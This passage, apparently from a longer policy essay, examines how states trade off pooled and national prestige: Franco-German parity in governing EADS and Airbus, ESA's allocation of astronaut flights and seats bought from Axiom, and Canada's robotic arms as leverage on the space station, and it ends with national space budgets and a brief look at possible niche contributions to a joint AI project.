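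The Senate report lists the workforce at each plant and the planned cuts, which give these totals:

| Country | Airbus employees | Planned cuts, including outside staff |
|---|---|---|
| France, with the headquarters | 21,650 | 4,300 |
| Germany | 21,350 | 3,700 |
| Britain | 9,500 | 1,600 |
| Spain | 3,000 | 400 |

Airbus counted its headquarters in Toulouse separately from its French business, on the grounds that it served all four countries. By that count, Germany lost 500 more jobs than France. If the 1,100 jobs lost at headquarters count as French, France lost 600 more than Germany. Each government could therefore cite a figure showing that the other country gave up more.

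Airbus also had new work to distribute. Toulouse became the only assembly site for the A350, and Hamburg expanded its assembly of the smaller A320 family. Airbus also began giving its engineers a common design platform. Dörfler and Baumann (2014), in *Learning from a Drastic Failure*, distinguish ad hoc reactions to the A380's problems from systematic ones. The common platform was systematic, while sending mechanics to Toulouse was ad hoc because it repaired aircraft without fixing the cause.

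### The Toulouse deal

On 16 July 2007 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the new French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, met at Airbus in Toulouse to present a simpler structure. Lagardère's statement *EADS core shareholders decide on changes in management and leadership structure* (2007) announced a single German chairman, Rüdiger Grube of DaimlerChrysler, and a single French chief executive, Gallois. Enders, a German, moved down to run Airbus under Gallois, with Brégier, a Frenchman, as his deputy, so the nationalities alternated from the chairman down.

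The statement promised to choose "the best man for the job" while keeping the company's balance. After five years the two countries would exchange the posts, and Lagardère would succeed Grube as chairman. Each side also gave up two board seats to independent directors. Most decisions now needed only a simple majority, but appointments to the top posts and major investments still needed the approval of both the French and the German directors.

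Sarkozy and Merkel announced at a summit who would run Airbus and EADS, and Sarkozy then said that the two "should be managed like companies and not like international organizations", according to HeraldNet's *EADS drops power sharing* (2007). Richard Aboulafia, an aviation analyst quoted by FlightGlobal, welcomed the simpler structure but thought Gallois and Enders "ideally suited to each other's jobs". Enders had almost no experience of commercial aviation and would be taking over Airbus in the middle of a crisis.

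Both France and Germany were divided internally over who had won. Merkel's aides saw the deal as a German coup, and a French union accused Sarkozy of handing over almost the entire company (Mail & Guardian's *Germans in charge* (2007)). In Germany, however, some EADS insiders feared that Gallois would run Airbus through Brégier and leave Enders powerless, according to the Washington Examiner's *Franco-German Clash Over EADS Comes To An End–For Now*. The Irish Times' *EADS shake-up aims to stem losses* described a face-saving exchange, in which France ceded control of Airbus for more freedom in the parent company, with its rockets and nuclear weapons systems. Because nobody could prove which post was worth most, both leaders could present the result as a success.

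The Washington Examiner listed jobs, technology and national prestige as the stakes. Jobs and technology mattered because each government expected an executive of its own nationality to protect its factories. But France and Germany already had almost the same number of Airbus employees, and they kept arguing over titles. Rotation helped because it let the two countries take turns holding a post that only one could hold at a time. Its drawback was that everyone knew in 2007 which nationality the next chief executive should have.

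France and Germany exchanged the posts in 2012, as planned. Enders became chief executive of EADS, Lagardère became its chairman and Brégier became head of Airbus. Gallois praised the board for deciding "in a dispassionate climate" (CAPA's *EADS Board of Directors announces future top management appointments and Board composition*).

### A failed merger and the end of the pact

In September 2012 EADS and BAE announced that they were discussing a merger, which would have brought Britain back as an owner. They abandoned the talks in October because the British, French and German governments could not agree on terms. Press accounts at the time reported that the strongest objections came from German officials, who feared that Germany would lose influence and work in a group run from France and Britain. A balance between two countries is difficult to extend to a third of similar weight, so parity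 between France and Germany had become an obstacle to the firm's growth.

The governments rewrote the shareholder pact two months later. Pocock reports in *EADS Cleans Up Its State Shareholder Act* that France and Germany gave up their vetoes over key decisions and agreed to hold 12 per cent each, with Spain holding 4 per cent. This made the German state a direct shareholder, as Le Grand and Ries had recommended in 2007. France and Germany would each have two of the twelve seats on the new board, and at least eight would go to independent directors. Enders said the company would now set its strategy "without any outside interference from specific shareholders". The states kept separate safeguards for national security, and EADS promised to consult France before voting its large stake in the French fighter manufacturer Dassault. Shareholders approved the reform in March 2013, and the company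 later renamed itself Airbus.

Pocock expected the two governments to go on choosing the chairman and chief executive, perhaps in rotation. For most of the following years a Frenchman held one post and a German the other, although Frenchmen held both for a year from April 2019. In April 2026 the board chose Amparo Moraleda, a Spaniard, to succeed the German René Obermann as chair on 1 October (Airbus' *All resolutions approved by shareholders at 2026 AGM* (2026)). Because the chief executive, Guillaume Faury, is French, her appointment leaves neither of the top two posts with a German. Twenty years earlier, EADS had delayed announcing a deputy's appointment because it had no German counterpart for him.

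Airbus' *Information Notice 2026* (2026) shows that the French and German states still hold equal stakes. Counting the directors shareholders approved in April, the board has four Germans, three French members and five people from other countries, two of them British. The division of factories has changed least. Toulouse assembles the large airliners and, with Hamburg, the A320 family, though Airbus also assembles that family in China and the United States. Britain still makes wings and Spain tail sections.

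### Whether parity was worth its cost

Parity seems to have made EADS harder to manage, but it did not nearly break the firm. In 2010 Gallois told FlightGlobal that the A380 and the A400M military transport had shown that EADS was "not managing problems in an integrated way". He had led the reform and had reason to justify it, but the deadlocks and delayed appointments support his account. Still, the other divisions kept EADS in profit in 2006, and customers placed 425 firm orders with Airbus at the Paris air show the following June.

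Parity should not be blamed for everything that went wrong with the A380, because airlines would not have bought more of the aircraft if its wiring had fitted. Airbus never recovered the roughly €25 billion it spent developing the A380, and Aviation Week's *Analyzing The Airbus A380's Premature End* attributes the failure to managers who misread the market.

The other reading is that France and Germany could not have formed a joint firm without parity. Nobody can test this, because it depends on what DaimlerChrysler would have done in 2000 if parity had not been offered. It is plausible, since the German side had BAE as an alternative partner and was unlikely to have joined EADS as the junior partner of the French state. However, parity does not always keep partners together, as the collapse of the Franco-German joint fighter project in 2026 showed.

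Airbus is now in a strong position. It delivered 793 airliners in 2025 and ended the year with orders worth €619 billion. In the first ten months of 2026 it delivered 621, up from 585 a year earlier (Orient Aviation's *Airbus reports 74 deliveries for October* (2026)). Boeing delivered 46 aircraft that October, while Airbus delivered 74 (CAPA's *Boeing reports 165 commercial aircraft orders and 46 deliveries for Oct-2026*). But Airbus has trouble building aircraft fast enough, and needed a record 160 deliveries in December to reach its annual target of 870, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026).

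This success doesn't show which of the two readings is right, because Airbus has outsold Boeing both with and without strict parity. It delivered more airliners than Boeing in every year from 2003 to 2006, when EADS had two chairmen and two chief executives. Boeing's mistakes helped Airbus in both periods. But the current figures do show that a firm which begins with an inefficient political bargain can still become a good competitor.

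Cooperation probably required equal ownership, since France and Germany had each put a national champion into EADS and neither would have wanted the other to control the result. It is harder to argue that cooperation required paired chief executives, since the governments abolished them after seven years and neither country left. Le Grand and Ries note that the founders had always described the dual structure as provisional, but it took the A380 crisis to end it. Cooperation never required incompatible design software. No government had asked for it, and Forgeard had tried to prevent it, but managers in a company with two chief executives failed to impose a common system on Hamburg.

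## National astronauts as status currency within ESA

France and Germany could share the top of Airbus equally because there were two posts and two states that insisted on parity. ESA has 23 members but has sent up little more than one astronaut a year. Astronauts are also much easier to recognise than board members. They wear a national flag beside ESA's badge, talk to schools in their own language and often meet the prime minister when they get home. Governments have therefore been willing to pay for seats on flights, and ESA and NASA have used seats to reward governments that pay.

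### One corps from several

France sent its first astronaut to a Soviet station in 1982, and West Germany paid for a Space Shuttle mission in 1985. ESA had a small astronaut corps, but both countries kept their own. The space station agreement of January 1998 made Europe a single partner, so national agencies with separate astronauts would have competed for the same flights.

In March 1998, ESA's Council approved merging national astronaut corps with its own. According to ESA's *Europe to set up a single astronaut corps* (1998), astronauts from the French, German and Italian agencies would join ESA's four, who were French, Spanish, Swedish and Swiss. ESA completed the merger in 2002. The merger still allowed national flights, because the new corps would also train for missions that national agencies arranged with the United States or Russia.

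ESA has since recruited two classes, in campaigns that each lasted about a year. Candidates went through psychological tests, medical tests and interviews, and the Director General made the final choice. In 2009 ESA picked two Italians, a German, a Frenchman, a Dane and a Briton. A second German, Matthias Maurer, joined later from the same campaign. For the class of 2022, ESA's *Marcus Wandt in spacesuit* (2024) reports more than 22,500 applications. The five career posts went to candidates from France, Spain, Britain, Belgium and Switzerland. ESA also chose John McFall, a British surgeon and former Paralympic sprinter, to help study how someone with a physical disability could fly. Eleven others joined a reserve and kept their ordinary jobs unless a flight came up.

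ESA says it selects astronauts on merit, but the results of its 2022 selection also suited its member states. Germany pays ESA more than any other state, yet no German or Italian won a career post. Each of those two countries already had two experienced astronauts, and each got two more people into the reserve. Austria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Sweden, which had no career astronauts in the 2022 class, each got one person into the reserve. Merit alone could have produced this distribution, but then its fit with members' interests would be a coincidence.

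### Who flies

Between 2013 and 2023, members of the permanent corps began 13 flights to the space station:

| State | Flights through ESA | Flights through a national deal with NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3 | 0 |
| France | 2 | 0 |
| Italy | 2 | 3 |
| Denmark | 2 | 0 |
| Britain | 1 | 0 |

Germany, Europe's largest financial contributor to the station, had the most flights through ESA, but otherwise flights were only loosely related to payments. Denmark had as many as France, although the first Danish flight, in 2015, lasted only ten days, while the other astronauts in the table all stayed for around five months or more. ESA can divide contracts finely enough to bring each state's return close to its payments, but it cannot divide astronaut flights in the same way. States have to take turns over many years, and a small contributor may wait a decade or longer.

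Italy shortened its wait for a flight by supplying NASA with space station hardware under a separate agreement. Luca Parmitano, an Italian air force test pilot from the class of 2009, made his first flight under that agreement. When NASA chose him for another mission in 2026, he thanked the Italian space agency for trusting him with a long flight "when I was just a rookie" (ESA (2026)).

### Britain pays late

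Human spaceflight is an optional ESA programme, and from the 1980s Britain declined to pay for it. The first Briton in space, Helen Sharman, flew to a Soviet space station in 1991 on a mission that the British government did not fund. ESA selected Tim Peake, an army helicopter test pilot, in 2009, although Britain still contributed nothing to the programme that would fly him.

In November 2012 Britain pledged €20 million to the station programme as a one-off payment. ESA assigned Peake to a flight six months later. Britain pledged a further £49.2 million in December 2014, and Peake spent six months on the station from December 2015. The two pledges totalled roughly €80 million, part of which returned to British firms as contracts.

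The order of events suggests that Britain bought Peake's seat but does not prove it. He might have flown anyway, since ESA had already trained him and everyone else in his class got a flight. But it would have been awkward to ask Germany and France to pay for a British astronaut's flight when Britain had opted out. ESA had also improved its bargaining position by selecting him first, because a refusal by British ministers to support human spaceflight might have left a particular British astronaut on the ground.

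Peake's flight did not make Britain a leading contributor. The government published a strategy for human spaceflight in 2015 and announced in 2017 that he would go back to the station, but he left the corps in 2023 without a second flight. By then his British successor, Rosemary Coogan, was in training. Britain cut its overall contribution to ESA in 2025 even though it had an astronaut in the corps.

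### Buying a seat

A government no longer has to wait its turn, because Axiom Space, a Houston company, organises short visits to the International Space Station in SpaceX capsules and sells places on them to governments.

Sweden was the first ESA member to use this route with an astronaut from the agency's reserve. *Swedish astronaut 'fast-tracked' to join crew of upcoming private Axiom Space mission* quotes an ESA representative as saying that Sweden had been offered a vacant seat and that it was then natural to call up Marcus Wandt, a Swedish fighter pilot. ESA made him a "project astronaut", a status that lasts for the duration of his mission duties, according to Axiom Space's *Marcus Wandt*. A project astronaut trains with ESA and flies under its name but does not join the permanent corps. ESA gains a flight without using one of its own, and the sponsoring state does not have to wait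 its turn.

Wandt took off in January 2024 for a stay of about two weeks. The state shared the cost with companies, including Saab, the aircraft manufacturer where he was chief test pilot. The Swedish government's *Sweden's latest astronaut in space* (2024) called Sweden a small country with an ambitious agenda, and the education minister hoped that Wandt would inspire young engineers. The same publication called him the third Swede in space, a count that includes Jessica Meir, a NASA astronaut born in Maine who has both Swedish and American citizenship. A government can therefore sometimes claim an astronaut whom another country selected, trained and flew.

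Poland followed in June 2025 with Sławosz Uznański-Wiśniewski, an engineer who had worked at CERN. Euronews (2025) reported a budget of €65 million. Polish Radio's *One year on, conference highlights impact of Polish astronaut's space mission* (2026) put the cost at nearly 290 million zloty (about €68 million), including the related payment to ESA. He carried out 13 experiments during the 20-day mission. Britain's two pledges had totalled only slightly more, for a flight that lasted nine times as long but came six years after Peake's selection.

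Polish ministers presented the flight as an investment. Finance minister Andrzej Domański claimed that each euro spent returned €3 to €6. According to Axiom Space, Waldemar Buda, the development minister who arranged the flight, said it would let Polish companies prove their equipment in orbit. But the Polish government's launch-day announcement, *Poland in the orbit. IGNIS mission launched!* (2025), opened with "Poland joins the space leaders". In his first message from orbit, addressed to "Dear Poles", Uznański-Wiśniewski called the flight a giant step towards the country's technological future (Notes from Poland, *Second Pole in space blasts off from Cape Canaveral*, 2025).

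The experiments do not explain why the astronauts had to be Polish or Swedish. Wandt ran two experiments for Swedish universities and about twenty from elsewhere, so an astronaut of another nationality could have run the two Swedish ones. Inspiring schoolchildren is a better reason to send a compatriot. It is also close to a prestige motive, because it depends on people at home seeing the achievement as theirs.

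Hungary, although an ESA member, went further and bypassed the agency. Its astronaut, Tibor Kapu, flew on the same mission as Uznański-Wiśniewski but came from a national programme called HUNOR. Central European Times' *Poland, Hungary return to space for first time in post-Soviet era* reports that the money came from a space budget overseen by the foreign ministry, and puts the cost at an estimated $50 million to $70 million for each national astronaut on board.

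### Three seats to the Moon

Places on Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, are much scarcer. In October 2020 NASA agreed to fly three ESA astronauts on Artemis missions in return for ESA's contributions to the Orion crew capsule and to Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit.

Aschbacher, ESA's Director General, announced in Bremen on 27 November 2025 that the seats would go to a German, a French and an Italian astronaut, with the German flying first. He gave Germany's contributions to ESA's exploration programmes as the reason, though Italy had just pledged almost as much. *1st European to fly to the moon will be German* (Pultarova, 2025) also connects the seats with industry. Airbus assembles Orion's service module, which supplies power and propulsion, in Bremen, while consortia led by France and Italy were building parts of Gateway. Aschbacher said the flight would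 be a source of pride "for their country and for Europe at large".

In February 2026, NASA changed Artemis III from a Moon landing to a test flight in Earth orbit. On 24 March it paused Gateway, which put in doubt the seats that ESA was earning by contributing modules. In April, Artemis II took three Americans and a Canadian around the Moon. No European was aboard, although a European service module powered the capsule.

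Within a week, Italy moved to protect its own access to flights. On 31 March it signed a statement of intent with NASA to cooperate on a lunar base, and its government said that at least one Italian would fly in return. European Spaceflight's *Italy Signs Agreement with NASA to Cooperate on Moon Base* reports that the Italian space agency expected this seat to add to those available through ESA. At the time, nobody knew whether ESA would keep any seats.

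On 9 June NASA named Parmitano the pilot of Artemis III, so the first European assigned to an Artemis crew was Italian after all. ESA said the revised mission needed a test pilot. European Spaceflight's *Italy Skips Crew Allocation Queue Thanks to Astronaut’s Test Pilot Experience* found this explanation plausible after reviewing the other candidates. Sophie Adenot of France had been a helicopter test pilot but was on the space station, and the other two candidates with similar experience were in the reserve. The leading German contenders, Maurer and Alexander Gerst, are scientists by training. Italy's separate deal may have helped Parmitano, but the only evidence for that is the timing.

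Two days later Aschbacher said that the Bremen allocation had applied to the programme as it stood then, and that ESA would have to renegotiate. The day after that, according to dpa's *German astronaut set for moon mission, European space agency says* (2026), ESA said that a German was slated for Artemis IV or V, though the decision was not final. It also corrected the impression, left by a remark of Maurer's, that he and Gerst would both go. Since Artemis III will stay in Earth orbit, a German could still be the first European to reach the Moon. In July ESA still hoped to place several Europeans on later missions (Nieuws.nl's *ESA onderhandelt met NASA* (2026)).

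Italy's position has improved further. In September NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that Italy was committing more than $5 billion to a lunar surface habitat and that two Italians would walk on the Moon as a result (European Spaceflight's *Italy to Spend Over $5 Billion to Send Two Astronauts* (2026)). That is more than Italy's entire pledge to ESA in Bremen, although the habitat will probably take much longer than the three years covered by the pledge. Much of the money will pay for work at Thales Alenia Space in Italy, so the deal also serves industrial aims.

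### A national symbol inside the pool

Pooled prestige does not stop ESA's members from caring whose citizen flies. When NASA chose Parmitano, Aschbacher said that Europeans could take pride in being part of the journey, but the reactions were more national. Perrone reports that Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, received Parmitano and spoke of "Italy's excellence in the space sector", while ntv's *Italiener profitiert offenbar von Strategieschwenk bei "Artemis"-Mission* (2026) described the choice as, for now, a disadvantage for Germany's own candidates. Germany had a strong claim to a share of the credit, because workers in Bremen assembled the service module that will power Parmitano's spacecraft, but building a module brings a country less admiration than supplying the pilot.

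Most ESA members have no astronaut in the permanent corps but have stayed in the agency. This is weak evidence that they are satisfied with other countries' astronauts, since they also belong for the satellites, science and contracts. Sweden and Poland are more informative because they already shared in ESA's flights and still paid extra to fly one of their own citizens.

National seats can nevertheless strengthen the joint body. *Poland in space* (2023), published by the Polish space agency POLSA, presented the country's coming flight together with a €295 million increase in its payments to ESA. Grzegorz Wrochna, who headed the agency during the mission, credits the flight with a further increase, to €700 million pledged in 2025. He has an interest in saying so, and the war in Ukraine gave Poland other reasons to spend more on space. Even so, Poland bought its astronaut's flight through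 ESA and then put more money into the common programmes.

Italy's lunar deal is harder to reconcile with pooling, because Italy negotiated it directly with NASA while ESA was trying to save seats for all its members. ESA is vulnerable because it depends on NASA for the seats it promises them. At the December meeting in Rome, it will ask ministers to redirect €260 million, freed by the American decisions, to new priorities that include European crew transport (Parsonson (2026), in *ESA to Redirect €260M From Existing Programmes to Fund New Exploration Projects*). With its own spacecraft, ESA could keep such promises without US agreement, but it would still have to choose whose citizen flew first.

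Demand may also shift beyond orbital flights as they become easier to buy. Nearly three years after Wandt's flight, six members of the Swedish parliament proposed a new national goal of putting a Swede on the Moon by 2036 (Parsonson (2026), in *Swedish MPs Want to Send Astronaut to the Moon by 2036*).

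## How small partners made themselves indispensable on the space station

Sweden and Poland bought single short flights to the International Space Station. Canada has sent astronauts there since 1999, earning their places largely by supplying a robotic arm that NASA needed to assemble the station.

A state can matter to a joint project by holding a share, which entitles it to a percentage of the benefits, or by supplying a part the other members cannot do without. Any government can enlarge its share by paying more, but how much the others need its part depends on the project's design. A state with 2 per cent of the shares may therefore still be able to delay the work.

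### The 1998 agreement

The station began as an American project, which President Reagan invited allies to join in 1984. In January 1998, fifteen governments signed an agreement that sits above separate memoranda between NASA and each of the other space agencies. *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA)* (2014) says memoranda alone were not enough, partly because each partner was committing billions of dollars over many years, which required its government's explicit approval.

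The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces the station agreement, under which American and Russian modules form the station's foundation, European and Japanese ones "significantly enhance" the station, and Canada's contribution is "an essential part" of it. Canada nevertheless holds the smallest share of the five partners.

NASA and ESA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) sets out how the United States leads the station partnership. NASA chairs the board that coordinates use of the station. If the partners cannot reach consensus in time, the chair can settle technical questions. A partner that objects may ask for consultations and meanwhile refuse to apply the decision to its own equipment.

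Russia keeps the whole of its own segment. The other four partners divide what remains after maintenance:

| Partner | Power and crew time | Laboratory space |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.6% | 97.7% of its own, 46.7% of Europe's and Japan's |
| Japan | 12.8% | 51% of its own |
| Europe | 8.3% | 51% of its own |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3% of the other three partners' |

Europe and Japan gave up nearly half of their laboratories in return for the power, cooling and other services the laboratories needed. Each partner's share is a poor guide to how much it mattered. Japan's share is more than five times Canada's, but NASA could have finished the station without a Japanese laboratory.

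### Paying in hardware

The partners use the same percentages to split the common running costs, which include mission control, supplies and crew transport. If these came to $1 billion in a year, NASA would owe $766 million, Japan $128 million, ESA $83 million and Canada $23 million. Under the agreement, the partners should send each other as little money as possible. They can barter instead, supplying hardware or services of an agreed value.

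Barter suits governments because the money goes to their own firms. By supplying a spacecraft instead of cash, ESA created work in Europe rather than Houston, and could distribute that work under its rule of geographical return. The two sides negotiate the terms of each exchange, so a partner with a skill that NASA lacks has a chance of good terms. Canada used barter from the start. NASA and CSA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) refers to an arrangement under which Canada would supply Dextre, a two-armed robot for delicate repairs, towards its share of the running costs.

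### Canada's arms

Canada had already built Canadarm, the arm that flew on the Space Shuttle from 1981. According to the Canadian Space Agency's *International Space Station FAQ's*, the government studied what Canadian industry could do before it proposed a servicing system for the station. The system's main component, Canadarm2, is 17.6 metres long and strong enough to move a Shuttle.

In *The International Space Station*, a briefing for Canada's Parliament, Myers (2001) listed international prestige first among the reasons given for taking part, though she thought the technical and economic gains mattered more in the short term. Canada insisted on operating the station's robotic arm so that it would still have a role once the station was complete.

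The Canadian government first expected to spend C$800 million, but estimates rose as high as C$1.9 billion. In 1994, under pressure to reduce its deficit, it renegotiated and brought the total down to about C$1.2 billion. It kept the arm, which the other partners needed, postponed a decision on building Dextre, and saved C$75 million by giving up regular use of its 2.3 per cent share. In 1997 it decided to build Dextre, which reopened the question of research access.

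Myers reports that Canada was assured one astronaut flight a year during the station's construction. Canadians flew there in 1999, 2000 and 2001, but not again until 2006, partly because the loss of the Shuttle Columbia had grounded the fleet. Canadians began long stays in 2009, 2012 and 2018. Joshua Kutryk was on board in November 2026. *Weekly ISS update* (Boucher, 2026) reported that a failed joint from Canadarm2 was then on its way back to Earth for analysis.

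Canada has had about as many long stays as its share alone would predict. With four non-Russian crew members aboard, 2.3 per cent of their time amounts to one six-month stay every five and a half years, and Canada's have come a little under six years apart on average. The arm's extra value was recognition. The word "Canada" on it is visible to the station's cameras, and in 2013 the Bank of Canada put the arm and Dextre on the five-dollar note. The Canadian astronaut Chris Hadfield, then commanding the station, presented the note from orbit.

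Canada offered a third robotic arm, Canadarm3, to service Gateway, the planned station in lunar orbit. In 2019 the government pledged C$2.05 billion over 24 years, much of it for the arm. Howell (2023), in *Artemis 2's Canadian astronaut got their moon mission seat with 'potato salad'*, describes four years of talks, drawing on the account of Ken Podwalski, a Canadian official who took part. Podwalski compared his country to a dinner guest known for an excellent potato salad, which gets the guest invited and lets them bring other things as well. He therefore advised colleagues to give low priority to modules and large rovers, which would be expensive and new to Canada.

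The Government of Canada's *A Canadian astronaut will fly to the Moon* (2020) announced a seat on Artemis II and a later flight to Gateway. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Artemis II* says Jenni Gibbons trained as a backup so that Canada would keep its seat if Jeremy Hansen could not fly. In April 2026, Hansen became the first person from outside the United States to travel around the Moon, while the robotic arm Canada had offered in exchange for his seat was still being designed.

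### Cargo ships, a laboratory and a service module

ESA covered its share of the station's running costs with the Automated Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed cargo ship that also raised the station's orbit. Five flew between 2008 and 2014. ESA named them after Jules Verne, Johannes Kepler, Edoardo Amaldi, Albert Einstein and Georges Lemaître, so several countries had one of their own honoured. But Russian and American ships could do most of the same work, so the station kept operating when ESA ended the series.

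ESA's next contribution was harder to replace. In 2012 it agreed to cover its share of the station's running costs from 2017 to 2020 by building the service module for NASA's Orion capsule, using technology from the cargo ship. The module supplies power, propulsion, and the crew's air and water. It is therefore on the critical path, meaning that any delay to the module delays the whole project.

Yet Canada had a seat on Artemis II and ESA did not, probably because Canada had asked for one. ESA had instead taken payment for its early work on Orion largely as relief from its share of the space station's running costs. ESA's service module is also much less conspicuous than Canada's robotic arm, because it sits behind the capsule and burns up before the crew lands.

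Japan's main contribution was Kibo, the station's largest laboratory, which has an outdoor platform for experiments. Kibo gave Japan a recognisable place in orbit but little leverage over the other partners. Its cargo ship made Japan harder to replace, and from 2009 to 2020 helped to cover Japan's share of the station's running costs. After the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA relied on the ship to deliver large replacement batteries for the station's power system.

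### Three conditions for a niche contribution

Podwalski's advice implies, more generally, that a small state may gain more recognition per euro by supplying one distinctive part than by taking a proportional share of everything. Nobody has measured this, so the argument rests on a handful of cases. They suggest that the part must be visible, hard to replace and on the critical path.

Brazil did not meet the second condition. It joined through a separate agreement with NASA in 1997, promising external storage platforms and other equipment in return for research access and an astronaut flight. It never delivered them, and NASA built its own platforms. Brazil's astronaut, Marcos Pontes, reached the station in 2006 on a Russian flight that his government paid for.

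Although Russia is not a small partner, its experience after 2022 shows how much a partner can be protected by supplying something the others need. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, but the space station's partners kept working with it. According to NASA, the station needs a continuous supply of propulsion spacecraft, and changing the present arrangement would take considerable time and money. Russia provides much of that propulsion. It was also protected by the station's 1998 agreement, which has no procedure for expelling a partner.

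A partner that the others need may have to give up some freedom in return. Any state can leave the station on a year's notice, but the agreement places a special duty on Canada. If it leaves, it must provide whatever hardware, drawings, software and spare parts the United States requests to keep the Canadian equipment working, and the two governments must agree on compensation. This clause makes any Canadian threat to withdraw much weaker, because the arm would stay on the station.

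### When NASA changed its plans

Canada's arm survived the station's early redesigns. Congress ordered a smaller station in 1990, and President Clinton ordered another redesign in 1993. By 2001 the plan had shrunk from 150 metres to 108, with room for at most six astronauts instead of eight. Myers observed that these changes were not critical for Canada because every version still needed the Canadian servicing system.

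Europe and Japan were more exposed to NASA's decisions. Under the memorandum, NASA was to supply the habitation module and rescue vehicle needed for a full crew of seven, but it dropped both in the early 2000s because of overruns. The crew did not grow to six until 2009, more than a year after the European laboratory arrived, so at first there was little crew time to share. In 2005 NASA also cancelled a centrifuge module that Japan was building for it in exchange for the launch of Kibo, though it still launched Kibo.

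The decisions of 2026 were harsher, and the United States cancelled the Mars Sample Return mission. ESA was responsible for the spacecraft that would bring the samples to Earth, but being on the critical path did not protect it from the cancellation. *ESA chief calls for greater European space autonomy* (Jones, 2026) links the loss of that mission and of Gateway to a demand for more independence. On this view, Europe had to choose between piloting and being "merely passengers".

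Canadarm3 lost its planned destination, the Gateway station, on 24 March, eight days before Hansen took off. *Canada's space industry faces its moment of truth* (Reevely, 2026) reports that the head of the Canadian Space Agency knew beforehand, but that MDA Space, which is building the arm, found out when everyone else did. The Government of Canada's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), which committed Canada and the United States to Gateway under NASA's leadership, had been in force for little more than three years.

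MDA kept working because its contract was with the Canadian agency. It plans to adapt the arm for the Moon's surface, where the joints must support the arm's own weight and withstand more dust. It can also sell the technology elsewhere. The Canadian Space Agency's *Canada begins detailed design, construction and testing of Canadarm3 for Gateway* (2024) notes that two planned commercial space stations had already chosen Canadian robotics. But Boucher's *NASA updates Moon Base CLPS program as Canada weighs Canadarm3’s future* (2026) reports that in November the government was still considering the future of its C$1.68 billion stake. The second Canadian flight is also in doubt, since it was to go to Gateway.

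Canada did well from the bargain because it collected its most valuable reward before the plan changed. The leading state chooses the design, and a new design can make a partner's essential part useless. Partners have responded by looking for parts that the new plan needs. European Spaceflight quotes NASA's administrator as saying that Italy's habitat will probably be the first real one on the lunar surface. ESA wants to order more Orion service modules to deepen its cooperation with the United States, according to Aviation Week's *Europe Plans More European Service Module Purchases*.

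ESA is also preparing for the end of the station. ESA's *The European Space Agency and Vast Build on Existing Mission Collaborations* (2026) describes an agreement with Vast, an American company developing a private station. The agreement covers possible astronaut flights, European equipment and European cargo or crew vehicles, so ESA may again be able to cover part of its costs by supplying hardware.

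### Possible equivalents in AI

Few parts of a shared frontier AI project would be as recognisable as the space station's robotic arm. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could offer something hard to replace and on the critical path, though most voters would not know what the machines were. Electricity is equally necessary, but many states could supply it. A state that specialised in testing models for safety would be on the critical path only if the members agreed not to release a model until it had passed the tests.

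## Why states kept national programmes beside the joint ones

CERN and ESA never required their members to close their national programmes. Britain and France went on building accelerators after CERN opened, and ESA's largest members still run their own space programmes. Governments may have paid for both partly because pooled prestige did not fully satisfy them, but the survival of national programmes does not prove this, since they can also serve purposes unrelated to prestige.

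### Hedges and other reasons

A hedge is a national capability that a state keeps in case the joint body fails, excludes the state or gives it too little credit. Britain had no hedge when Brexit cut it off from the secure signal of the EU's navigation satellites, so it had to start planning its own system.

Some national spending helps a state benefit from its membership of a joint programme. According to Europhysics News (1976), Britain's Science Research Council spent more than £30 million on access to international facilities, including CERN, and over £35 million on central facilities for British scientists. Part of the £35 million supported British experiments at CERN. A country that paid its contribution but trained no physicists and built no detectors would have gained little from CERN's accelerators. ESA's members have a similar incentive to spend at home, because a country can win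 its share of contracts only if its firms can do the work.

Armed forces also want satellites they alone control. The German government's answer to a parliamentary question, *Pläne der Bundesregierung für den Raumfahrtsektor* (Bundestag, 2025), notes that the EU's treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

One way to separate these motives is to imagine that the joint body became perfectly reliable and fair. States would no longer need a national programme as a hedge, but training and test sites would become more valuable, and armed forces would still want their own satellites. The motives are harder to separate in practice because one programme often serves several of them, and governments rarely admit to distrusting their partners.

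### Four space budgets

The table compares civil space spending in four large ESA members. The budgets come from the OECD's *Germany* (2026) and its companion pages on France, Italy and the United Kingdom. European Spaceflight's *Germany, Italy, and the UK Slash ESA Contributions by €430M* (2025) gives three of the payments to ESA, and Altagrove's *France's Macron urges faster military space development* (2026) gives the French one. Three of the states cut their payments in 2025, so the last column shows what the share would have been if each had paid a third of its three-year 2022 pledge.

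| State | Civil space budget, 2025 | Paid to ESA, 2025 | ESA share | ESA share at the 2022 pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €2,457m | €952m | 39% | 47% |
| France | €2,443m | €1,091m | 45% | 43% |
| Italy | €1,968m | €800m | 41% | 52% |
| Britain | €888m (£762m) | €320m | 36% | 71% |

Germany, France and Italy therefore spend about as much outside ESA as through it, or somewhat more. Some of the spending outside ESA is also joint, since the OECD's totals include Europe's weather satellites and each country's estimated payments towards EU space programmes. In Germany's draft budget for 2026, ministries planned to spend €1.77 billion on space, including €982 million for ESA and €123 million for weather programmes. That left about €660 million for everything else, not counting the core funding of DLR, the national aerospace centre.

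Britain depends most on ESA. The 2025 figure understates this because Britain's payment that year was only about half the annual average it had pledged. RAND Europe reports that 70 to 75 per cent of the UK Space Agency's annual budget goes to ESA activities, close to the figure in the last column.

Italy has been putting a smaller share of its space funding through ESA. The OECD put that share at 51 per cent in 2022, but its count left out most of the money from Italy's post-pandemic recovery plan. *L'economia dello spazio* (2026), from the Italian industry ministry (MIMIT), counts €7.8 billion of public funding up to 2028. ESA accounts for €3.5 billion (45 per cent), the Italian space agency for €2.3 billion, and the recovery plan and other national bodies for €2 billion.

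National programmes can work through the joint agency instead of competing with it. ESA manages Italy's largest, a group of Earth observation satellites called IRIDE, under contract. Italy owns the satellites but did not have to assemble a second team of engineers to supervise them. According to Altagrove's *ESA 2026 budget up 7.6% with early effect of ministerial conference* (2026), contracts of this kind with individual governments make up 7.9 per cent of ESA's budget for 2026.

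### What stays national

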